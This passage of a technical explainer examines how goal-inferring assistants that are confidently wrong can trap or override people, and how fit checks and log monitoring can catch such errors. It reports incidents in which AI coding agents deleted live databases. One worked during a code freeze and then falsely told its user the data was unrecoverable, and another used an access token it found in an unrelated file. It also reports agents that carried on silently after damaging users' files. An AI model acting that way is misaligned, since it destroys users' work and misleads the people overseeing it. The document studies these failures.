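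A sum can still favor taking away somebody's last options. If the user and the bystander each have 1 bit, an action that gives the user 3 bits and leaves the bystander with 0 raises the total from 2 to 3. Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that gives more weight to people with little power:

combined power = −log2 (sum of 2^(−ξ × individual power) over all people)

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, the same action lowers combined power from 0 to about −0.17, so the assistant would reject it. No gain for the user could make up for the bystander's loss. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested the formula in simulations. Like the sum of empowerments, the formula could also make the assistant less useful to the person it is supposed to help.

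## What goes wrong when the assistant is confident of the wrong goal?

Posterior entropy measures only how unsure the assistant is about the person's goal. A bonus weighted by it therefore shrinks as the assistant grows confident, even if it is confident of the wrong goal, and then gives the person little protection.

In the yard with exits A and B, a hybrid that uses entropy as its mixing weight w clears only A once the probability of A reaches about 0.98. Very different events can take it there. In each of these invented cases, the assistant gives A a probability of 0.988, and w is 0.095:

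| What happens | Actual probability that the person wants A |
|---|---|
| The person takes four steps towards A, and the assistant's model is right | 0.988 |
| The person takes two steps towards A, and the assistant's β is twice too high | 0.90 |
| The person takes four steps towards A out of habit, as they would whichever exit they wanted | 0.50 |
| The person takes four steps towards C, an exit missing from the assistant's list | 0 |
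| The person takes four steps towards A, then decides to go to B | 0 |

### A goal that isn't on the list

Suppose a step towards C has a probability of 3% if the person wants A and 1% if they want B. The step is unlikely under either goal, but it still triples the odds of A. Four such steps have a probability of less than one in a million even if the person wants A. That should suggest a problem with the list, but the assistant rescales its probabilities to add up to one, which leaves only the odds of 81 to 1 in favour of A. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) notes that such methods consider which hypothesis is correct but not whether any of them is.

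More evidence doesn't help. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The closest candidate may still be a bad one. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) notes that this measure is particularly sensitive to outliers, so one odd movement could determine which goal the assistant infers. If a movement has a probability of 1% under A and 0.001% under B, it favors A by 1,000 to 1, although it would be strange under either.

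The assistant can become confident even when two wrong goals, A and B, fit equally well. If the true goal, C, lies midway between them, each step might be equally likely to look like a step towards A or towards B. The odds then drift at random. After 16 steps, there is a 45% chance that the assistant is at least 98.8% sure of A or of B, and after 100 steps the chance is 76%. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect with two equally bad statistical models.

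Neuroscientists saw probability concentrate in this way when they tried to identify which model had generated a simulated brain circuit. In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, they removed the true model from the list of candidates, and the probability went to one or two of the remaining models instead of spreading evenly.

Bobu and colleagues found a similar error with a robot arm. They asked 12 people to guide the arm as it carried a cup of coffee to a table, and to keep the cup away from their own bodies. The robot's list of things people might care about included the distance to a laptop but not the distance to the person. From one starting position, some of the paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the distance to the laptop. The researchers had designed the method to detect missing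 objectives, but it failed to do so in this case, though it succeeded when the paths passed close to the laptop.

Language models can have trouble with missing options too. *MIST* (2026) tested them as smart-home assistants. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, missed only 10.6% of the requests that called for a clarifying question. But when a user asked for a device that the home didn't have, all the Gemini 2.5 models made errors more than 70% of the time, often by attempting an action anyway. Ambiguous requests are apparently easier for models to recognize than requests that match none of the available options.

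### Too much trust in each action

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly each action counts as evidence. Doubling it squares the odds from each step, so in the yard 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, and two steps give 81 to 1. The assistant becomes 98.8% sure after two steps instead of four. If the original β was right, the true probability after two steps is 90%, so the assistant is wrong one time in ten.

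The bonus helps with an error of this size. Without it, the assistant would commit after one step, when it gives A a probability of 0.90 but the true probability is 0.75. Clearing A alone is then worth 0.75, less than the 0.8 for clearing both exits. The hybrid waits for the second step, when clearing A alone is worth 0.90. But if β is four times too high, the hybrid puts the odds of A at 81 to 1 after a single step and commits as early as the assistant without a bonus.

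*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that a robot's posterior entropy falls as the β it assumes rises. It also proves that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true goal falls exponentially with the assumed β. In the yard, a person who wants B steps towards A 25% of the time. An assistant that assumes twice the true β puts that probability at 10%, and one that assumes four times the true β puts it at 1.2%, so it treats an ordinary slip as near-proof that the person wants A.

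In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and they recommend erring on the low side. But a low β also has a drawback for a hybrid. At half the correct value, the assistant would need eight steps to reach 0.988, and it would keep clearing both exits for most of that time.

### Changes of mind and habits

A person may also change goals after the assistant has correctly identified the first one. If they take four steps towards A and then turn towards B, the probability of A returns to 50% only after four steps towards B. The assistant needs eight steps towards B to be as sure of B as it was of A, and it may have sealed B by then.

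*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) simulated people who steered a robot arm towards one coffee cup and then tried to reach another. In one version of the system, people who switched late couldn't redirect the arm. Their inputs chose between cups while the system was unsure of the goal, but once it was confident, the same inputs only changed how the arm approached the first cup. A different training objective fixed this in the simulation.

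When people infer someone's goal, they seem to allow for changes of mind. The review *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes a model of how people infer goals from movement. The model matched human judgments only after researchers let the goal change along the way or include subgoals.

Habits cause a different error. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe a person who walks to work by the same unnecessarily long route four days in a row. The noisily rational model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best choice as an independent accident. They found that in some environments the model predicted people's actions no better than a random baseline.

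In their example the goal is known, but the same assumption of independence can make the assistant falsely confident when the goal is unknown. If a person always starts by walking along A's side of the yard, their first four steps are no evidence of which exit they want. The assistant treats each step as separate evidence and multiplies four factors of 3 together.

Frequent measurements can have the same effect. Suppose a person's single push of a joystick favors A by 1.5 to 1. The probability of A should be 60%. If the software records the push ten times and treats each reading as a new decision, it calculates a probability of about 98%.

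### The deadlock

An error can also become permanent. In the stuck runs that Du and colleagues described, the assistant put a block on the person's goal. The person then waited, which gave the assistant no reason to move the block.

A person who wanted an open cell would normally walk to it, so waiting beside a block could be strong evidence that they want the cell underneath. To use that evidence, the assistant would need a model in which people wait next to goals they can't reach, and a list of possible goals that includes the covered cell. If the cell isn't on the list, waiting can at most shift the assistant's belief from one wrong goal to another.

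The useless switches described earlier also stopped the person from giving evidence, but the assistant was unsure at the time, so the bonus stayed at full weight. If the assistant is already confident when the deadlock begins, the bonus stays small.

### Which failures a hybrid could prevent

Du and colleagues pointed out that switching to the empowerment objective would end the deadlock, but a hybrid would switch only if the bonus still had enough weight when the person got stuck. This suggests that a hybrid would help more in one of their two failing conditions than in the other, though this is an inference from how the conditions worked, and they did not test it.

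When every cell was a candidate, several possible goals would usually remain after a few steps. If w is entropy divided by its maximum, narrowing the goal to five equally likely cells on a 25-cell grid would still leave w at 0.5. A hybrid could therefore have prevented many of the failures in this condition, either by not covering the goal or by uncovering it later.

When the list held only two wrong cells, one or two steps could lead the assistant to strongly favor one of them. A hybrid could have helped in trials where the person's steps fitted both cells equally well, but much less in trials where the steps pointed to one of them. Du and colleagues didn't report the assistant's probabilities at each failure, so their results don't show how many trials were of each kind.

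Even a small bonus could free the person if moving the block did not reduce expected goal value. Suppose w is 0.095, the person can reach 12 cells, and uncovering the goal would add one. This gain of 0.12 bits would add 0.011 to the weighted sum. If moving the block reduced expected goal value by more than about 0.012, for example by delaying help with the wrong goal, the assistant would not move it.

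### Overriding the person

Confidence in the wrong goal can also make the assistant work against what the person is doing. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a user steering a robot arm towards a drawer when the robot's list of goals contains only a notepad and a roll of tape. The notepad is next to the drawer, so the robot gradually becomes confident that the user wants the notepad. When the user steers away from the notepad towards the drawer, the robot's commands conflict with the user's and the arm gets stuck.

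An assistant that never overrode anybody would avoid this, but it would sometimes be less helpful. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) shows that when a person makes mistakes, a robot that acts on inferred preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. It also analyzes how the first robot's performance degrades when it misjudges what the person cares about or how rational they are, and suggests that robots should err towards obedience. A faded empowerment bonus doesn't push a hybrid in that direction. It rewards leaving the person in control, but at a weight of 0.095, a confident belief about the goal can easily outweigh it.

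### Actions that can't be undone

Language-model agents have taken irreversible actions on false assumptions, although they have no explicit goal posterior or empowerment bonus. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) gave an AI agent a request that deliberately didn't specify which files counted as large or what the "default configuration" was. Some readings of the request were far more destructive than others. The audit found that the agent could act on its own assumptions instead of asking, and make errors such as deleting large parts of the workspace.

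*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases in which coding agents deleted a live database:

- In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit did so during a declared code freeze. It told the user that the data couldn't be restored, but the platform's rollback restored it.
- In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club relied on an outdated record of the system and deleted the database along with its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff had another copy.
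- In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS ran into a login problem during a test task, found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the storage that held both the database and its backups. The provider recovered the data from its own backups.

Not all of these mistakes were about what the user wanted. The DataTalks.Club agent, for instance, was wrong about the state of the system. But in each case the data survived only because there was a copy or recovery tool the agent couldn't reach, not because the agent had doubts.

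Developers have tried to limit such damage by telling assistants to consider how much harm a mistake would do. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's guidelines, since reorganized, which told the assistant to make a reasonable attempt at a request unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm. One example was sending a text meant for the user's spouse to an ex. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly distinguish between final actions and those the user can correct afterwards. This approach is sound, but a falsely confident assistant will underestimate the expected harm. If a mistake would do 20 units of harm and the assistant puts the chance of one at 1.2%, it expects 0.24 units of harm. If the real chance is 10%, the expected harm is 2 units.

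An empowerment bonus could still prevent the most destructive actions after it has mostly faded. In the weighted sum with w at 0.095, even an action with the maximum goal value of 1 isn't worth taking if it reduces the person's empowerment by more than about 9.5 bits compared with doing nothing. Deleting years of work might reduce it that much, depending on how the designer measures empowerment. But this protection also weakens as the assistant becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.999, the limit rises to about 87 bits.

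### Help that seems to confirm the guess

Once the assistant acts on a wrong guess, its help can change what the person does. In the yard, suppose the person wants B, but the assistant clears A and seals B. The person walks out through A because it is the only exit. If the assistant still treats each step towards A as three times as likely for a person who wants A, it becomes more certain that A is the goal. With a correct model, those steps would not change its estimate, since anyone who wanted to leave would take them. If the assistant also kept a record of past goals, it might start the next day expecting the person to want A.

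In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched thousands of simulated situations for failures in the software for hindsight optimization, the hedging method that Javdani and colleagues developed. They found a loop of this kind when two bottles stood one behind the other. A simulated user steered almost perfectly towards the farther bottle, but the robot arm stopped at the nearer one.

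The software assigned a smaller remaining penalty to a goal when the arm was close to it, so the probability shifted to the first bottle as the arm passed near it on the way to the second. The arm's movement towards the first bottle then canceled out the user's input, which kept the arm close and the probability high. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that this would mean "fighting" the robot. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm. The method is designed to hedge between goals, so hedging alone doesn't prevent false confidence.

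An assistant can also influence the evidence about a person's goal in useful ways. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) describes assistance designed to draw out commands that make the person's intention clearer. An assistant without that aim may obscure the intention by making it easy to go along with its guess and hard to do anything else.

People also can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes reports of AI agents that damaged users' files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware of it. The reports cover many kinds of error and don't show how often agents make them, but they suggest that an assistant shouldn't treat a user's silence as evidence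 that it guessed right.

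## Can an assistant notice that its confident belief is wrong?

An assistant that considers only exits A and B reaches odds of 81 to 1 for A after watching a person take four steps towards C. Those odds only compare A with B. The assistant also knows that its model gives each of those steps a probability of 3% if the person wants A. Choosing at random among four moves would give each one a probability of 25%, so the assistant's best explanation predicts the person's behavior worse than random guessing.

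Most ways of catching a confident mistake start with an absolute test of how well the best goal predicts what the person does. The systems that use such a test have no empowerment bonus, so the test's effect in a system with both can so far only be calculated.

### A "none of these" hypothesis

The simplest version adds one entry to the list of goals, "none of these", under which every available action is equally likely. Suppose the person has four possible actions, and the assistant starts with 5% on "none of these" and 95% on goal A. The person then takes four steps that would each have a probability of 0.1 if they wanted A. Each step is 2.5 times as likely under "none of these", so the odds of "none of these" rise from 1 to 19 to about 2 to 1.

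Posterior entropy would be a poor way to turn this into a mixing weight. It is 0.91 bits after four steps, but after eight steps "none of these" stands at 98.8% and entropy is down to 0.10 bits. The bonus would fade again just as the assistant became sure that it didn't know the goal. A better formula is:

w = probability of "none of these" + (1 − that probability) × entropy of the listed goals

In the yard with three exits, clearing all three is worth 0.5 to somebody who wants A or B. If expected goal value covers only the listed goals, the weighted sum gives:

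| Poorly predicted steps | Probability of "none of these" (= w) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Clear A only |
| 1 | 12% | Clear A only |
| 2 | 25% | Clear A and B |
| 3 | 45% | Clear all three |
| 4 | 67% | Clear all three |

The extra entry does little harm when the list includes the person's goal. If a step towards A has a probability of 0.6 for somebody who wants A and 0.2 for somebody who wants B, the probability of "none of these" falls to 0.3% after four such steps, and the hybrid still commits to A at the fourth step.

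This check would miss the deadlock in which the person waits beside a block that covers their goal. If the software counts only movements as actions, waiting gives it nothing to check, and the probability of "none of these" doesn't change. The designer has to count waiting as an action and give it a probability under each goal. Suppose there are now five actions, all equally likely under "none of these", so that waiting has a probability of 20%, while a person who wants A and has a clear path would wait only 2% of the time. Two waits then raise the probability of "none of these" from 5% to 84%, which restores the bonus.

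Those numbers are generous, because people also stop to think or to let the assistant finish. Standing still for ten seconds is a single decision, so software that counts each second separately would raise the alarm whenever somebody paused. If the assistant believes that the person's goal is the cell they are standing on, it would also take their waiting as a sign that they have reached it.

### Estimating the fit through β

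The rationality parameter β offers a more gradual check. It normally describes how reliably a person picks good actions, but Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use it to measure how far to trust the model. In their example, a small drone crosses a room where someone is walking. The software keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after every movement. When the person moves in a way the model didn't expect, low values become more probable. The predicted positions then spread over more of the room, and the drone leaves the person more space. Between updates, the software evens out the probabilities slightly, so old observations count for less.

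They replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people around a simulated drone and compared this method with two fixed values of β, one very low and one high:

- When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer. It also finished sooner.
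- When people visited two known goals and then an unlisted one, the adaptive version came about as close to them as the others did, but finished several seconds sooner.

The last case most closely resembles a missing goal, and in it the method saved time but did not improve safety. The drone also only had to avoid people, and those people were not reacting to it. A later paper, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), uses a low and a high value of β. The low value depends on how wide a range of human actions the designer wants to guard against.

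An assistant can estimate β and the goal together. In the yard, it might start out 95% sure of its usual β and give the other 5% to β = 0, which makes every action equally likely whatever the goal. After the person takes four steps towards C, the assistant would give β = 0 a probability of 99.8%. Random steps reveal nothing about the person's goal, so the assistant would return to roughly its initial even odds, giving A a probability of 50.1%, whereas an assistant with a fixed β would give it 98.8%. The β = 0 hypothesis works like "none of these", but it keeps the entropy over goals close to 1 bit, so an entropy-weighted bonus needs no special formula.

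Bobu and colleagues use a joint estimate of this kind to detect when a robot's list of things people care about is incomplete. The robot reports a problem if the most likely β is below a threshold for every hypothesis. When 12 people guided a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, a concern on the list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they guided it to protect their own bodies, which was not on the list, confidence was low for every hypothesis, except for the paths described earlier that also avoided the laptop.

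The second version works while a person pushes the arm to correct it. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the things it knows about. Somebody who pushes sideways to straighten a tilted cup may also bring the arm a little closer to the table. A push straight down would have done that with less force, so the robot infers that the person wanted something else and learns little from the push.

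Another 12 people tried this in four tasks. The robot carried the cup too high in two of them and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each kind of mistake, the robot's list included the feature people had to correct in one task and left it out in the other. When the feature was missing, the robot with the fit check made significantly smaller errors than one that learned from every push, and people reported less unwanted learning. When the feature was on the list, the two robots did about equally well. This is good evidence that a fit check can reduce the errors caused by a missing feature without hurting performance when the list is complete, at least for short tasks with very few features.

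Bobu and colleagues needed labeled data for this. They recorded pushes from a separate group whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot should be able to explain. They also point out two limits that matter for a hybrid. First, a longer list of hypotheses is less likely to omit the true goal, but an omission is harder to notice because something on the list usually fits a few actions well. Second, a poor fit could come from a wrong list or a wrong model of the person, and the method can't distinguish the two. The difference hardly matters for a bonus based on channel capacity, but a bad model of the person would also distort a bonus based on individual power.

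### Recovering when the person changes goals

Evidence for a person's old goal can keep influencing an assistant after the person has changed goals. If the person took 20 steps towards A and then turned towards B, the hybrid in the yard would need to see 17 steps towards B before it stopped being committed to A.

Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, avoid this by assuming that the person may switch goals at any step, with probability Δ. Before each new observation, the software moves some probability from each goal to the others:

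new probability = (1 − Δ) × old probability + Δ / (n − 1) × probability of all other goals

Here n is the number of goals. The formula limits how confident the software can become, so a long history can't lock it into a belief. The choice of Δ can determine whether a hybrid ever commits. Jain and Argall used 0.1, which in the yard would keep the probability of A below about 95% however long the person walked towards it. The hybrid needs almost 98%, so it would never commit. With Δ at 0.01, the limit is about 99.5%. The hybrid still commits after four steps, and a single step towards B undoes the commitment.

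In the study, 12 novices steered a robot arm with a joystick and sometimes changed targets partway. After a change, an older method that weighed the whole path so far was often confident of the wrong target. The filter did significantly better on a score that penalizes confident errors, though the two methods didn't differ significantly in how much of the time they were right. The filter took longer to start helping after a change, but people still finished their tasks faster with its help than without any. The robot's help also depended on the gap in probability between the two likeliest goals. It gave no help when the gap was below 30 percentage points, and it never took more than 70% of the control.

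The filter moves probability only among goals on the list, so it doesn't help with C unless the list includes "none of these". If it does, the filter also limits how far the probability of "none of these" can fall. Without the filter, four steps towards A lower that probability so much that it would take seven poorly predicted steps to pass 50%, compared with four from its starting value.

More recent work drops the assumption that all past actions serve the current goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps somebody cook one of up to 30 recipes. It tracks several subsets of the person's past actions that could each belong to a single recipe. If somebody who seems to be making a salad reaches for chocolate, and no tracked subset fits any known way of making a recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then looks for earlier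 actions that could still be relevant, giving priority to those that many recipes share. The robot does widely useful jobs itself, which leaves the person with the steps that reveal what they are making.

This method beat Jain and Argall's filter with three kinds of human behavior. However, if somebody switches from salad to stew while chopping vegetables, the robot can't detect the change until they do something only one of the dishes needs. The robot also treats its list of goals as complete, so it would interpret an unlisted dish as a switch to a listed one. And because its record of ways to cook each recipe is incomplete, it could mistake an unusual way of cooking for a change of plan.

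### Adding goals to the list

Detecting that a goal is missing doesn't reveal what it is. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) define an open-universe assistance game, in which an assistant helps a person whose set of goals can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question.

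Exact inference is intractable in such a game, so the method, GOOD, uses language models for each part. After every round of conversation, one model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the person has only implied, and removes unlikely ones. In one version, a model then compares the sets in pairs and picks the more likely one given the conversation. A set guides what the assistant does if it wins often enough and the uncertainty about its win rate is low enough. Sets that fall short become possible topics for more conversation.

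A test on 30 multiple-choice questions measured ranking candidate goals separately from generating them. When the candidates included the right answer, pairwise comparison ranked it first every time, while simpler prompts did so 56–63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, every method scored only 27–37%. Ranking was therefore close to solved in this small test, and the main difficulty was generating the true goal.

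In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring, though their scores correlated well with people's in two smaller comparisons. GOOD could be useful in a hybrid with an empowerment bonus because it lists goals in plain language, so a user could read the list and see that theirs is missing. The assistant could rely on the bonus until someone adds the goal.

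### A minimum weight for the bonus

A designer could skip detection and instead set a minimum weight for the bonus so that it never fades completely. In the two-exit yard, if the bonus has weight w, an assistant that is certain of A scores 1 − w for clearing A alone and 0.8 × (1 − w) + w for clearing both. Clearing both scores higher whenever w is above one sixth. If the minimum weight is above one sixth, the assistant never commits to one exit, even when it is right about the goal. If the minimum is below one sixth, an assistant that is certain clears A alone, as it would with no bonus, and a person who wants B gets no protection.

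A minimum weight below about 0.15 has no effect on this choice, because the entropy-based weight is still above that level when the assistant commits. The useful range, between 0.15 and one sixth, is narrow and changes with the task. If clearing both exits were worth 0.95, the critical weight would be about 0.05.

A minimum does help against extreme actions. If w never falls below 0.1, the assistant won't give up more than 9 bits of the person's empowerment, however sure it is, whereas the limit described earlier keeps rising as the assistant becomes more certain.

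### False alarms, delay and asking

A fit check has to trade speed against false alarms. Suppose again that the assistant is otherwise sure of A. If A really is the goal and the model of the person is right, a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that "none of these" will ever overtake A, however long the interaction lasts:

| Starting probability of "none of these" | Poorly predicted steps to pass 50% | Highest possible rate of false alarms |
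|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 25% |
| 5% | 4 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 6 | 1.0% |

Real people will cause more false alarms than this, because no model of them is exactly right. Masters and Sardina found in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that even slightly irrational behavior leads goal-recognition systems to odd conclusions. In one of Bobu and colleagues' tests, people had to keep a cup close to the table, an objective on the robot's list. Most lowered the cup gradually, while the mathematically best path went straight down and then along the table. Single demonstrations therefore seemed to fit that objective poorly, and the robot needed all 12 to identify it clearly.

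In the yard, a false alarm loses the person 0.2 in value, the difference between clearing exit A and clearing both exits. A missed alarm loses them the whole value of their goal, so the designer should accept quite a few false alarms. This balance would change if the assistant became useless whenever it was in doubt.

Delay is more serious when the assistant can't undo its actions. In the table of poorly predicted steps, the assistant prefers to clear A alone until the second step. If it acts then and the rubble seals the other exits, the person stays trapped even if the probability of "none of these" reaches 67%. A designer could require the assistant to pass a fit check before any irreversible action. This needn't slow it down much, since the check can use actions the assistant has already seen. After four steps towards C, each with a probability of 3% under A, an assistant with this rule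 would hold off.

An agent that acts on one written request has hardly any behavior to test, so the rule is weaker and the agent has more reason to ask. Asking can also be quicker than waiting for evidence. Suppose asking subtracts 0.1, as before, and the answer lets the assistant clear the right exit, whichever it is, for a total of 0.9. With "none of these" at 5%, clearing A is worth 0.95, so the assistant shouldn't ask. After one poorly predicted step, clearing A is worth 0.88, so asking is better. This happens three steps before "none of these" passes 50%. The question has to be open, so that the person can name an exit the assistant hasn't considered.

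But people can't always answer. Ghose and colleagues give the example of a mason who moves indoors when it starts to rain and can't tell the robot because of the noise and hearing protection. Jain and Argall note that having to state one's goals adds to the mental effort of working with a robot. A fit check doesn't require the person's attention, so it seems most useful for deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

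### Finding errors in interaction logs

Some mistakes will pass every check made during the task, such as a habit that happens to look like a listed goal. Developers can still look for them afterwards. For this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose the satisfaction floor, which is the minimum for goal revelation mentioned earlier that also works when goals overlap. It needs two averages from the logs:

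- **Efficacy (P)** is the share of interactions in which the person achieved the goal they were pursuing.
- **Specificity (K)** is the average number of listed goals that an interaction satisfied, whether or not the person wanted them.

With N goals on the list, q = K / N is the success rate one would expect by chance. The floor, in bits, is:

P × log2(P / q) + (1 − P) × log2((1 − P) / (1 − q))

Suppose there are four goals and each interaction satisfies exactly one. If people get what they want 90% of the time, the floor is 1.37 bits. If an update makes the assistant more prone to confident mistakes and success falls to 60%, the floor drops to 0.40 bits, which should prompt the developers to investigate.

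Developers need to check more than the floor, which measures how far results depart from chance in either direction. They also need to check that the success rate P is above the chance rate q. If the assistant sent everybody to a goal they didn't want, P would be zero and the floor would be 0.42 bits, slightly higher than with 60% success. This is one reason not to train an assistant to raise the floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement, and they recommend using the floor only for monitoring.

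Each logged interaction needs one label for which listed goals it satisfied and another for which goal the person was pursuing. Software can often work out the first from the record of what happened, but the second is much harder to get. It can't come from the assistant's own inference, because if the assistant confidently achieves A for everyone who wants B and then records A as their goal, its efficacy will look perfect. The second label has to come from another source, such as asking a sample of users afterwards. With 400 answers, an efficacy of 90% would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

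The floor also covers only the listed goals, so a survey should let people answer "something else" and developers should count those answers separately. For a hybrid, developers could sensibly calculate efficacy only for interactions in which the bonus had almost faded. If the assistant was 99% sure of the goal in those cases but people got what they wanted only 70% of the time, developers would have good reason to suspect it was overconfident, though they would still have to rule out cases where it identified the right goal but failed to help.
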